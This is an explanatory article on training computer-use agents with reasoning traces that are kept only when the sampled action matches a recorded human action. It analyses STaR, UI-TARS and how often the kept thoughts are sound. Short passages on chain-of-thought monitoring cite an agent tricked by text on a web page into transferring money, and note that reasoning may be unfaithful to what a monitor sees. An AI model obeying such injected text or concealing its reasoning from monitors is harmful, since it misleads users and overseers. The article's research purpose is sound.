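# Selecting reasoning traces by matching a known action: what it does and does not guarantee about the reasoning

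## Agents that write a thought before each action

Selecting reasoning traces by matching a known action produces training data for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing one command after another. Developers start from recordings of people at work. For each recorded step, they have a language model write several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a command, and they keep the ones whose command matches what the person did. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used this method for an agent that operates a screen. Developers compare only the commands, so they don't check whether the reasoning is good or had anything to do with the command that follows it.

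### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, often with images, and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of open tools, data and models for agents that operate a desktop computer, gives the example of a request to insert a table with five rows and two columns in the slide named "Features". This request is the instruction. The software around the model takes a screenshot, called the observation, and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model might then write a thought, such as "The Features slide is open. The table command should be under Insert, so I will open that menu." It then writes an action in a fixed notation, such as click(412, 63), where the numbers are screen coordinates. The software performs the click, the menu opens, and a new screenshot goes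 to the model as the next observation. The loop runs until the model issues an action that ends the task or reaches its step limit.

These agents choose from a small set of actions. Wang and colleagues use a dozen, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing a string, pressing a key combination, waiting, and ending the task by reporting success or failure. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the XLANG Lab, describes an agent that receives only screenshots from the computer and sends it only mouse and keyboard events, so it can work in almost any program a person can use. The agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) can give several actions in a single response, and it receives the next screenshot only after all of them have run.

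A trajectory consists of the instruction followed by the observations, thoughts and actions in order: (*I*, *o*₁, *t*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *t*₂, *a*₂, …). Agents that don't use a screen can be described the same way. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, describe program-repair agents as producing triples of thought, action and result. In one of their examples, the agent thinks that it needs to inspect where the code uses a function *foo*, then searches for calls to *foo*. The search result serves as the next observation, in place of a screenshot.

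The format goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary agent picks each action based on its context, meaning everything it has received and done so far. *ReAct* also lets the model write thoughts in free-form language. Each thought is added to the context, which the model uses as input for whatever it writes next, but it doesn't act on the environment or bring back an observation. Within the loop, a thought can therefore affect an action only by being in the context. The context also contains the instruction and the screenshot, which may be enough to determine the action on their own, so a thought that precedes an action didn't necessarily influence it. For example, if the screen shows one large button marked "Continue", the model may click it whatever thought it has written.

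### Learning from recordings that contain no thoughts

A general-purpose model learns from enormous amounts of text, but little of it shows how to operate a spreadsheet click by click. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Training on trajectories of tasks done well, usually by people, is called fine-tuning on demonstrations, or behaviour cloning. For each step in a trajectory, the training procedure gives the model the instruction and the history so far, then adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated output more probable.

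When an agent writes a thought before each action, each step of a demonstration contains a thought *t* and an action *a*. *WebSTAR* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the sum over all steps of −log *p*(*t*, *a* | context). By the product rule for probabilities, each term is the sum of −log *p*(*t* | context), which trains the model to write the demonstrated thought, and −log *p*(*a* | context, *t*), which trains it to produce the demonstrated action after that thought. The objective does not depend on whether the thought is true, so the model learns to write thoughts like those in the data even when they are false.

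The difficulty is where to get those thoughts. Wang and colleagues built a tool that runs in the background on a volunteer's or contractor's own machine. It records video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that programs such as screen readers use. A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, so a set of rules condenses them. The rules reduce mouse movements to the start and end points of a click or drag, join successive key presses into one string of typed text, and combine Ctrl and C into one key combination. The developers then pair each action with a video frame from just before it. For clicks, they use a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a frame with the pointer already on the correct button would reveal the answer.

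The tool produces a clean list of screens and actions. The list shows that a person opened the Insert menu, but not why. The person may have already known the program, guessed, or inferred it from trying another menu a moment earlier. *UI-TARS* and *Qwen-CUA* both start from demonstrations with the same gap; the annotators for *Qwen-CUA* did not give detailed reasoning at every step. Of the ten earlier datasets that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, six contain no "inner monologue" and four contain a short one.

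Recordings from ordinary workplaces would have the same gap on a larger scale. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*, citing Reuters). The company later suspended the programme after an engineer found that the collected data was accessible across the company, and it has not said whether any of it trained a model (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Even years of such recording would have captured employees' reasons only where they happened to type them.

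People can write the thoughts when only a few are needed, as Yao and colleagues did for the handful of worked examples they placed in front of the model. The collection that Wang and colleagues assembled has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps, or roughly 420,000 thoughts, so developers use a model to write them. In *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of video demonstrations by people, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the reasoning afterwards. It averages 194 words per step, while each action is a short piece of code. If every token counts equally in training, an agent that learns from these steps spends far more of its training imitating the model's reasoning than the person's clicks.

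### What developers want from a thought

One reason to have an agent write thoughts is that they may lead to better actions. Yao and colleagues point out that getting from a context to the right action can take many unstated steps, and they compare thoughts to the inner speech of someone cooking, who notes that there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce. Similarly, an agent can write down a plan, track which parts are finished, or notice that the last click did nothing. Thoughts can also preserve information from screenshots that are no longer in the context. *Qwen-CUA* keeps at most 20 screenshots in the context and replaces older ones with a placeholder, but it keeps the thoughts and actions from those steps. A price seen at step 3 is therefore still available at step 40 if a thought or an action contains it.

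Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out a deeper version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so an intermediate result from near the top can re-enter at the bottom only once the model has written it out as a token. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud on hard tasks from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could manage without it. Many single steps at a computer, such as pressing an obvious button, seem easy enough to manage without written reasoning.

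The other reason for wanting thoughts is that people can read them. A person can follow an agent's thoughts and step in, and a second program, called a monitor, can scan them and flag suspicious actions for the developer's system to block or pass on for review. Thoughts can reveal problems that the actions alone would not. For example, a bank transfer may look ordinary even when the thought before it is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which Korbak and colleagues give as an example of a model tricked by text on a page.

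These two uses have different requirements. To improve the action, a thought only has to make the right action more likely, which it can do even if it uses abbreviations no outsider can follow or misdescribes half the screen. To help a reader check the agent, a thought has to be legible and disclose what matters about the action, but it need not improve the action. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties relevant to the second use. They call a reasoning step faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produced the output, and a behaviour monitorable when a given kind of monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does. A faithful thought may be too technical for the monitor to judge, and a monitor may detect bad behaviour from the output alone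 even when the thought is unfaithful. They hold that evidence for one property does not establish the other, which seems right.

Korbak and colleagues argue that thoughts can be useful as one safety layer among several even if they don't fully account for the model's reasoning. They add that a harmless-looking thought is weak evidence that the agent is harmless when the model could have done the reasoning internally.

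### Four ways for a thought to be good

Four meanings of "good reasoning" matter for judging a thought that developers have selected by its action. A thought is *sound* if its claims are true and its steps support the action. It *agrees* with the action if a reader of the thought would infer the action the model took. It has *causal influence* on the action if changing the thought would change the action. It is *useful as training material* if a model reasons better after training on thoughts like it.

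Reasoning can be correct and useful for teaching even if it had no influence on the answer. For example, a pupil working on 12 × 15 might copy the answer, 180, from a neighbour and then fill in some working above it: 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 5 = 60, and 120 + 60 = 180. The working is correct and agrees with the answer, but it didn't influence the answer, because the pupil had already written the answer down. A classmate could still learn to multiply by studying those lines.

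Suppose a second pupil copies nothing and writes 12 × 10 = 110, 12 × 5 = 70, and 110 + 70 = 180. This working did produce the answer, but it contains two errors that happen to cancel, and a classmate who learned from it would be worse off. A third pupil works carelessly and gets 170, then copies 180 from a neighbour, so the working and the answer disagree. A teacher who marks only the last line gives all three pupils full marks.

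By reading the working, the teacher can check whether it is sound and whether it agrees with the answer. Reading can't show whether the working influenced the answer, because a pupil who copied the answer can write working that looks just like honest work. To detect the copying, the teacher would have to intervene, for example by changing a line of the working and asking the pupil to continue from there. To find out whether the working teaches anything, someone has to learn from it and then try a new exercise.

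Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the reasoning in language models, also judges an attempt by its final result. The model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the common name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a version in which a program gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure used to train R1-Zero. The model produces 16 outputs for a question, the correct ones are rewarded, and each output's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A second reward covers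 format, chiefly whether the reasoning is between the prescribed tags, and neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. *Qwen-CUA* applies the same method to whole tasks performed by a screen agent. A program checks the state of the computer at the end, without comparing the agent's actions to a recorded sequence, and every token the model wrote, in both thoughts and actions, receives the same score. Over many rounds, thoughts that help the model reach correct results become more common, and so can thoughts that merely tend to appear alongside them.

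## How thought-action pairs are sampled and matched

### STaR

Developers selected reasoning by its result for question-answering models before they did so for agents that operate a screen. They had large sets of questions with known answers but little written reasoning, much as they now have recordings of clicks without thoughts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write the missing reasoning itself. The method starts with a pretrained language model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples that include a rationale, the paper's word for a thought that precedes an answer. Each round has four steps.

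1. The developer puts the worked examples in front of every question, and the model writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and discards the rationale if the two differ.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the remaining questions, rationales and answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

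The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Going back to the original model in step 3 guards against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. It also means that each round's improvement carries over to the next only through the rationales. When the model gets a question wrong, the full version of STaR gives it a second attempt, called rationalization, in which it sees the correct answer before writing its rationale.

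Nobody reads the rationales. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is a claim about averages, so it can hold even if many of the kept rationales are bad.

STaR takes a single rationale per question, built by always choosing the most probable token. To collect more correct answers, Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The resulting models were consistently worse. More of the correct answers followed incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless. This matters for agents because the method used for them needs several different samples per step, which requires some randomness.

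### Why discarding failures resembles reinforcement learning

Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter approximates a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. A model that writes a rationale *r* before its answer *y* to a question *x* gives each answer the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum runs over every rationale it might write. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward over the whole dataset is

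*J* = Σᵢ E[ **1**(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) ],

where a hat marks what the model wrote, and **1**(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To increase *J*, the training procedure needs its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights. The expectation is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since ∇*p* = *p* · ∇log *p*, the gradient is

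∇*J* = Σᵢ E[ **1**(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇log *p*(*r̂*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ].

This kind of reinforcement learning multiplies each sample's gradient term by 0 if the answer is wrong and by 1 if it is correct. Only correct samples contribute, each with the same gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on its rationale and answer would use. Fine-tuning only on the correct samples therefore pushes the weights in the same direction. In practice the match is only approximate, because STaR uses the model's most probable output instead of a random sample and takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales.

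As with fine-tuning on demonstrations, training on a rationale with a correct answer makes the whole rationale more probable, including any sentence that was false or irrelevant to the answer.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes an idealised filter that keeps each sampled rationale with a probability equal to the chance that it leads to the known answer. Since a finished rationale usually leaves little doubt about the answer, keeping every sample with a correct answer has nearly the same effect. The kept rationales are therefore the model's usual ones, reweighted by how often the right answer follows them. The paper also notes that drawing the same number of samples for every question gives easy questions a larger share of the training data, because they yield more correct samples.

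### What reinforcement learning does with the failures

Much of the evidence about selecting reasoning by its outcome comes from reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap between the two methods matters. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on mathematics problems. Its filtering method, RAFT, differs from STaR because it draws several responses per problem (four in these experiments) and continues training the current model instead of returning to the original. RAFT++ adds two corrections because the model changes while it is still training on responses it wrote earlier.

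They compared these with two methods that also learn from wrong answers. Reinforce, with a reward of +1 or −1, makes correct responses more probable and wrong ones less probable. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, scores responses relative to others in their group. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
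|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The best filtering method came within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues connect the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. A model trained only on its successes soon writes much the same solution every time and stops finding new ones. They think training on wrong answers helps mainly by preserving that variety.

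Some wrong answers harmed training, since Reinforce improved markedly when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems on which every response was wrong. GRPO already filters out those problems, because each response has the same reward as the group's average and so scores zero. Part of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce therefore comes from this filtering.

Results from reinforcement learning about which thoughts a correct outcome encourages should apply reasonably well to filtering, because both methods make every token of a successful sample more probable without checking its reasoning. Results about what training suppresses apply less well, because a filter never directly lowers the probability of a thought that led to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning also repeats the selection over hundreds of rounds, so a small bias has more time to grow than it does when developers filter a dataset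 once.

### Thought bootstrapping in UI-TARS

Qin and colleagues filtered reasoning by matching actions instead of answers. They first used ActRe, in which a model sees the action recorded for a step and writes a thought to justify it. They were concerned that such a thought might fit the action only superficially, because the model already knew which action it had to lead to. They therefore added a second stage, thought bootstrapping, which hides the action from the model.

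At step *n* of a recording, an early checkpoint of UI-TARS (a copy of the model saved partway through its development) receives the instruction, the earlier screenshots, thoughts and actions, and the current screenshot *o*ₙ. It then writes a series of pairs,

(*t̂*ₙᵢ, *â*ₙᵢ), for *i* = 1, 2, … up to a maximum number of tries,

and the developers select pairs for which *â*ₙᵢ = *a*ₙ, where *a*ₙ is the recorded action. The earlier actions in the context also come from the recording. The checkpoint thus always starts from the screen where the person was, even if its own samples for the previous step would have led elsewhere.

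Take a shopping page that lists several hundred jackets, with a search box at the top and two buttons, Filter and Sort, underneath. The instruction is to find a waterproof jacket under £100. Nobody has narrowed down the list yet, and the person in the recording clicked Filter. Suppose the checkpoint writes these five pairs:

| Sample | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The list mixes all materials and prices. The Filter panel should let me choose waterproof and set a limit of £100." | click Filter | kept |
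| B | "The list already shows only waterproof jackets, so I just need the Filter panel to set the price." | click Filter | kept |
| C | "I will sort the jackets by price, lowest first." | click Filter | kept |
| D | "Proceed to the next step." | click Filter | kept |
| E | "Searching for 'waterproof jacket' will remove most of the unsuitable ones, and I can check the prices after that." | click the search box | rejected |

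Sample A is what the developers hope for. B, C and D also pass, although B rests on a false belief about the page, C states a different action from the one that follows, and D gives no reason. E fails because the person in the recording did something else, even though its reasoning is sound and its action would have moved the task forward. The samples are invented, so their proportions don't indicate how common each kind is in real data.

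### What counts as a match

The condition *â*ₙᵢ = *a*ₙ needs a tolerance for clicks, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. Qin and colleagues don't say what tolerance they used. In their review of agent benchmarks, they say an action usually counts as correct only if both its type and its details, such as the typed text or scroll direction, match the recording. For locating an element on the screen, the usual test is whether the predicted point falls inside the element's bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it.

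*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete set of rules for matching the actions of an agent that works on phones and websites. The paper uses them as a reward in reinforcement learning, not to select thoughts, but the comparison is the same. The action type must be identical, a click must fall inside the recorded element's box, and typed text must be close enough to the recorded text. If any check fails, the accuracy reward is zero.

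Checking whether a sampled click lands inside the target element's box works better than measuring its distance from the recorded click. Suppose the Filter button runs from 260 to 340 pixels across and 165 to 195 down, and the person clicked at (300, 180). A sampled click at (272, 170) hits the button, but a 20-pixel distance limit rejects it. If the Sort button begins at 350, a 60-pixel limit accepts a click at (355, 180), which opens the wrong menu. Recordings often contain only the click's coordinates, so the box has to be added. Yang and colleagues had a second model draw it from a description of the intended element, and they dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside the box.

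A sampled typing action matches if its word-level F1 score against the recorded text exceeds 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of sampled words that appear in the recorded text, with recall, the share of recorded words that appear in the sample. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the person typed "waterproof jacket", then "mens waterproof jacket" has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.8, so it matches. "Jacket not waterproof" gets the same score and also matches, although it means the opposite. "Rain jacket" is a sensible search, but it scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

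Matching is loosest for scrolling. A scroll in UI-TARS has a position and a direction but no distance, so any two downward scrolls match under a rule that compares only direction, even if their thoughts describe looking for different things further down the page.

Yang and colleagues call this kind of reward partially verifiable. An action that matches the recording is valid, but one that doesn't match may be valid too, because several actions may advance the task and the recording contains only one of them. The rule rejects sample E, for example, although its action is valid. The definition also assumes that the recorded action is correct. If it is wrong, a sample that matches it repeats the mistake. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of AndroidControl, a widely used collection of phone recordings that was also used for UI-TARS.

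The filter probably catches some of these errors, since a model reading the screen is unlikely to click on an arbitrary wrong spot. Yang and colleagues use this to clean their data. They have a model predict each step's action ten times and discard the step if fewer than three predictions match the recording. Together with the box check, this reduced about 170,000 steps to 81,000.

### Steps that no sample matches

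If the checkpoint produces the recorded action with probability *q* in one try, the probability of at least one match in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For a hard step with *q* = 0.05, ten tries yield at least one match only about 40% of the time, and 0.5 matches on average. For an easy step with *q* = 0.8, they yield eight on average. A developer who keeps every match would therefore collect, on average, sixteen times as many thoughts for the easy step as for the hard one. Keeping only one pair per step reduces this imbalance, but about 60% of the hard steps would still have none.

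Qin and colleagues don't explain what they did with such steps, but they report adding thoughts to all of their recordings, which suggests that the unmatched steps kept the thoughts from ActRe.

Other developers state what they do when no sample matches the recorded action. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, use nearly the same filter for desktop agents and drop a step if none of its ten samples fits. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-v3*, first check by hand that the recorded action is correct, then show it to the model and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Dropping the step loses training data where the model is weakest. Showing the action keeps those steps, but the dataset then mixes thoughts written without seeing the action, on easy steps, with thoughts written to fit it, on hard steps.

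### Variations on the filter

In *ANCHOR*, a single recording serves several tasks. Opening the file manager, going to Downloads and clicking report.pdf could be the start of attaching the report to an email, renaming it or moving it to another folder, so the reason for each click depends on the task. Wei and colleagues give the model one of these tasks, the history and the current screenshot, and sample ten actions with reasons. They then ask the model whether each action is consistent with the screenshots from before and after the recorded step. They keep a reason only if its action passes this check and matches the recorded one. Because the extra check applies to the action, samples A to D on the shopping page would all pass it.

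Ye and colleagues made a change that could affect the result more. After a model has written a thought, they use the thought alone, without its original context, to predict an action, and compare that prediction with the recorded action. Sample D would very likely fail because "proceed to the next step" doesn't identify a button. C should also fail because its thought points to Sort. B would still pass because its false belief leads to the right button. This version tests whether the thought contains enough information to arrive at the action, but doesn't show that the model relied on that information when it also had the screenshot.

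Amazon's *Scaling agent reasoning with variations* describes a related method the company uses in production. A model replays the actions of a recorded web task and replaces the original thoughts with new ones. At each step it tries several continuations of its own earlier reasoning and keeps one consistent with the recording. Amazon values the method because several coherent explanations can support the same action. The model may explain a click as part of a long plan, a check that the last click worked, or the correction of an earlier doubt. This makes the training data varied, but it also means that a matching click can't show which explanation, if any, produced it.

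### Matching one step and checking a whole task

Matching compares one sampled action with one recorded action, on a screen the person reached. The program doesn't have to run, so matching takes little compute and works on old recordings of programs that no longer exist. The alternative is to let the agent finish the task and check the result, for example whether the basket contains a waterproof jacket under £100. Sample E would pass this check if the rest of the run succeeded, because any route to the goal counts.

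A successful run can still contain bad steps. The agent might open the wrong menu, close it again and finish the task, and checking only the final state would let through every thought in the run. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) therefore also checks each step. A model uses the task, action log and screenshots to label every step of a successful run as reasonable or unreasonable, and only the reasonable steps become training examples. Qin and colleagues also filtered whole runs at a later stage of UI-TARS. They removed runs that broke simple rules or received low scores from a model. For some of the remaining runs, annotators found the first error and kept only the steps before it.

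Checking a whole task is also less certain when no program can inspect the result. Wei and colleagues had a model judge whether each run succeeded. When people reviewed 100 of the runs it had approved, they agreed with it on 87.

How often an agent matches recorded steps says less than one might expect about how often it completes tasks. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability *J* of completing a task of at most *H* steps:

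*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*).

Here *M* is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action on a recorded screen, and *η* is the average probability that it takes a different but valid action. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a screen and how often that screen appears in the recorded data, so it measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. The bound assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action and that the agent reaches only screens the recordings cover. Suppose a run has ten steps, *C* = 1 and the match rate is 0.9. If most of the mismatches are valid alternatives, say *η* = 0.08, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. If none of them are valid, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Step matching gives the same score of 0.9 in both cases because it doesn't measure *η*.

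### The argument for a causal link

Qin and colleagues report no experiment that isolates thought bootstrapping, such as training one model on bootstrapped thoughts and another on thoughts from ActRe. They do compare UI-TARS with and without written thoughts, but they switch the thoughts on and off in the same trained model, so the comparison can't show what the selection contributed. Their case for this stage rests on an argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

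1. The model wrote the thought without knowing the recorded action.
2. The model produced its own action after the thought.
3. That action matched the recorded one, so it was correct.
4. Therefore the thought led to the correct action, and selecting such pairs works by "ensuring that the reasoning aligns causally with the chosen action".

The model's input doesn't include the action, but a checkpoint already trained on the same recordings might have memorized some of them. The screen can also make the action obvious, so that the model selects the Filter button before it generates any text and then generates a thought to fit. Measuring the effect of hiding the action requires comparing thoughts generated without the action in the input to thoughts generated with it.

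The thought and action also come in the order described, but order alone doesn't show that the thought influenced the action. In sample D, nothing in the thought could direct the model to the Filter button, so the choice must have come from the instruction and the screenshot. The same may be true of sample A, even though its thought looks sensible, and only intervening on the thought can show whether it is. Sample C raises the separate question of whether the thought and action agree, since a reader of the thought would expect a click on Sort.

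The third premise holds except where tolerances are loose or the recordings contain errors. But a correct action can follow an unsound thought, as in sample B, so how much a match should raise confidence in a thought depends on how often unsound thoughts are also followed by matches. Only inspecting the kept thoughts can show whether such cases are rare or make up a large part of the data, and sample E is a reason to inspect the rejected thoughts as well.

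Qin and colleagues also claim that bootstrapping produces better annotations than ActRe does. This could be true even if the causal claim is false, just as a pupil who copied an answer can still have written correct working above it. To test whether the annotations are better, developers have to train models on the selected thoughts and measure how well they reason on new tasks. They should also check for habits that don't affect the match, such as confident claims about parts of the page the model never looked at, because the filter doesn't remove them.

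## What a matching action says about the thought, in probabilities

How much a match says about a thought depends on how often the model would have taken the same action after other thoughts. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *x* be the context, *t* a thought, and *a*\* the recorded action. The model writes the thought with probability P(*t* | *x*), then takes the recorded action with probability P(*a*\* | *x*, *t*), which is the thought's match rate. The thoughts that pass the filter have the distribution

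P(*t* | *x*, *a*\*) = P(*t* | *x*) · P(*a*\* | *x*, *t*) / P(*a*\* | *x*).

The denominator is the average match rate over all the thoughts the model might write in that context. A thought with twice the average match rate is therefore twice as common in the kept data as it was before selection.

On the shopping page, suppose 60% of the model's thoughts plan to use the Filter panel and lead to a click on Filter 90% of the time. The other 40% plan to search and lead to that click 5% of the time. The average match rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, so plans to filter make up 0.54/0.56, or 96%, of the kept thoughts. If correct plans to filter and those based on a false belief about the page, like the one in sample B, both have a match rate of 0.9, selection increases their shares by the same factor.

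### Thoughts as missing data

In statistics, P(*t* | *x*, *a*\*) is a posterior, a distribution updated on an observation, and the thought is a latent variable, something the model assumes but the data don't record. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, built a training method for question answering on this reading. Their aim is to make the known answer more probable, averaged over every rationale the model might write. In the notation for agents, the gradient they need is

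∇log P(*a*\* | *x*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *x*, *a*\*) · ∇log P(*t*, *a*\* | *x*).

This is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, averaged over thoughts drawn from the posterior. Sampling thoughts and discarding those whose actions don't match produces such draws. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes alternating between drawing reasoning from the posterior and fine-tuning on it as expectation-maximization, a standard method for learning from incomplete data.

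The filter therefore has a sound statistical purpose, which is to make the recorded actions more probable. But the posterior describes only which of the model's written thoughts tend to come before this click, not what the person was thinking. The thoughts don't have to be correct, either. Phan and colleagues found that their model's thoughts sometimes reached correct answers for the wrong reasons, and that this didn't seem to stop the model improving on most tasks.

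### Thoughts that make no difference

Suppose the action depends only on the screen, so the match rate is the same after every thought. Then P(*a*\* | *x*, *t*) equals P(*a*\* | *x*), the two cancel, and the kept thoughts have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones. The filter removes some wrong clicks but does not change the share of false thoughts. If 40% of the model's thoughts on that screen were false, 40% of the kept thoughts are false too.

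Filtering also changes little when the average match rate *q* is high, even if thoughts do matter. The unfiltered thoughts are a mixture of kept ones, with weight *q*, and rejected ones, with weight 1 − *q*, so removing the rejected ones can't change the share of any kind of thought by more than 1 − *q*. At a step with *q* = 0.95, if 30% of the thoughts were false before filtering, at least 26% are false afterwards.

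Whether matching favors sound thoughts has to be checked one step at a time, because pooling steps can make it seem to when it doesn't. For example, suppose 60% of thoughts are sound at an easy step, where every thought has a match rate of 0.9, and 5% are sound at a hard step, where every thought has a match rate of 0.2. The thought doesn't affect the action at either step. But with one sample from each, the expected share of sound thoughts rises from 32.5% before filtering to 50% among the kept ones, because the easy step contributes more of the kept data.

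If match rates differ between thoughts in the same context, the text of the thought has some influence on the action, because the model computes the probabilities of its next action only from the context and the thought. But the difference doesn't show which part of the text is responsible. A thought can misdescribe the page for three sentences and end with "so I will click Filter", and that ending may account for the whole match.

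Phan and colleagues found an extreme case of this. Their program reads the answer from the end of the rationale, for example from the words "The answer is (a)". In one experiment they trained a second model, called a guide, to write rationales after seeing the correct answer. The guide learned to write what the ordinary model would have written until the end, then paste in the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning led there. The two models' probabilities diverged by about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and about 42.5 nats over the final answer, where zero means no difference. Agents that sample without seeing the answer can't copy it, but a filter that checks only the action likewise accepts a trace regardless of what comes before the last sentence.

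### The share of sound thoughts among kept traces

To find out how many kept thoughts are sound, it is enough to know three numbers for a step. Let *p* be the share of sound thoughts before filtering, α the match rate after a sound thought, and β the match rate after an unsound one. β is the rate of lucky matches. Then

sound share among kept traces = *p*α / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)β).

If α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the sound share on an easy step with *p* = 0.6 is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. On a hard step with *p* = 0.05, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%. With the same match rates, the filter keeps mostly sound thoughts on the easy step and mostly lucky matches on the hard one.

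Before filtering, the odds that a thought is sound are *p* to 1 − *p*. A match multiplies these odds by α/β, which is 4.5 here. The odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75 on the easy step, and from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 4 on the hard step. With these rates, most kept thoughts are sound only if more than 18% of all thoughts were sound before filtering.

The assumption Zelikman and colleagues made about correct answers and better rationales amounts to α > β. This guarantees that filtering raises the share of traces with sound reasoning, but that share may still be low.

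### More tries bring in more lucky matches

Developers usually sample several times per step so that hard steps also get a thought. The table compares one try per step with up to eight, keeping the first match, for a dataset with equal numbers of the easy and hard steps above.

| | Easy step | Hard step | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound thoughts before filtering | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Steps with a kept thought, one try | 62% | 23.5% | 43% |
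| Steps with a kept thought, up to eight tries | nearly 100% | 88% | 94% |
| Sound share of kept thoughts, one try | 87% | 19% | 68% |
| Sound share of kept thoughts, up to eight tries | 87% | 19% | 55% |

Retrying doesn't change the share of kept thoughts that are sound at either step, because the first match is a draw from the same posterior no matter how many tries it takes. But it raises the proportion of kept thoughts that come from hard steps, from 27% with one try to 47% with up to eight, and most of the matches at hard steps are lucky. The dataset ends up with about 1.8 times as many sound thoughts as with one try, but 3.1 times as many unsound ones.

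If the developer keeps every match from eight tries, the expected share of traces with sound reasoning goes back to 68%, because each step then contributes traces in proportion to its match rate and easy steps dominate the data.

Covering the hard steps can improve training. Phan and colleagues show that STaR's objective weights each question by the model's current chance of answering it, so hard questions contribute little and the model may not learn to answer them. The objective of their own method, TRICE, removes this weight, as does retrying until a match. On 27 reasoning tasks, STaR finished with a rationale that reached the known answer for 91.6% of training questions, compared with 98.8% for TRICE. TRICE also answered 72.8% of test questions correctly, against 62.0% for STaR, although it differs in other ways, such as learning from wrong answers. So wider coverage can be worth having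 even if a smaller share of the thoughts are sound. But a developer who reports only that 94% of steps now have a thought leaves out the drop in that share.

### When rewards for correct answers favour correct reasoning

In reinforcement learning there is a positive result. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning whenever α exceeds β. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete, which is close to soundness. Their proof concerns the score that GRPO gives each response relative to its group, called the advantage. Below, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The theorem has two assumptions:

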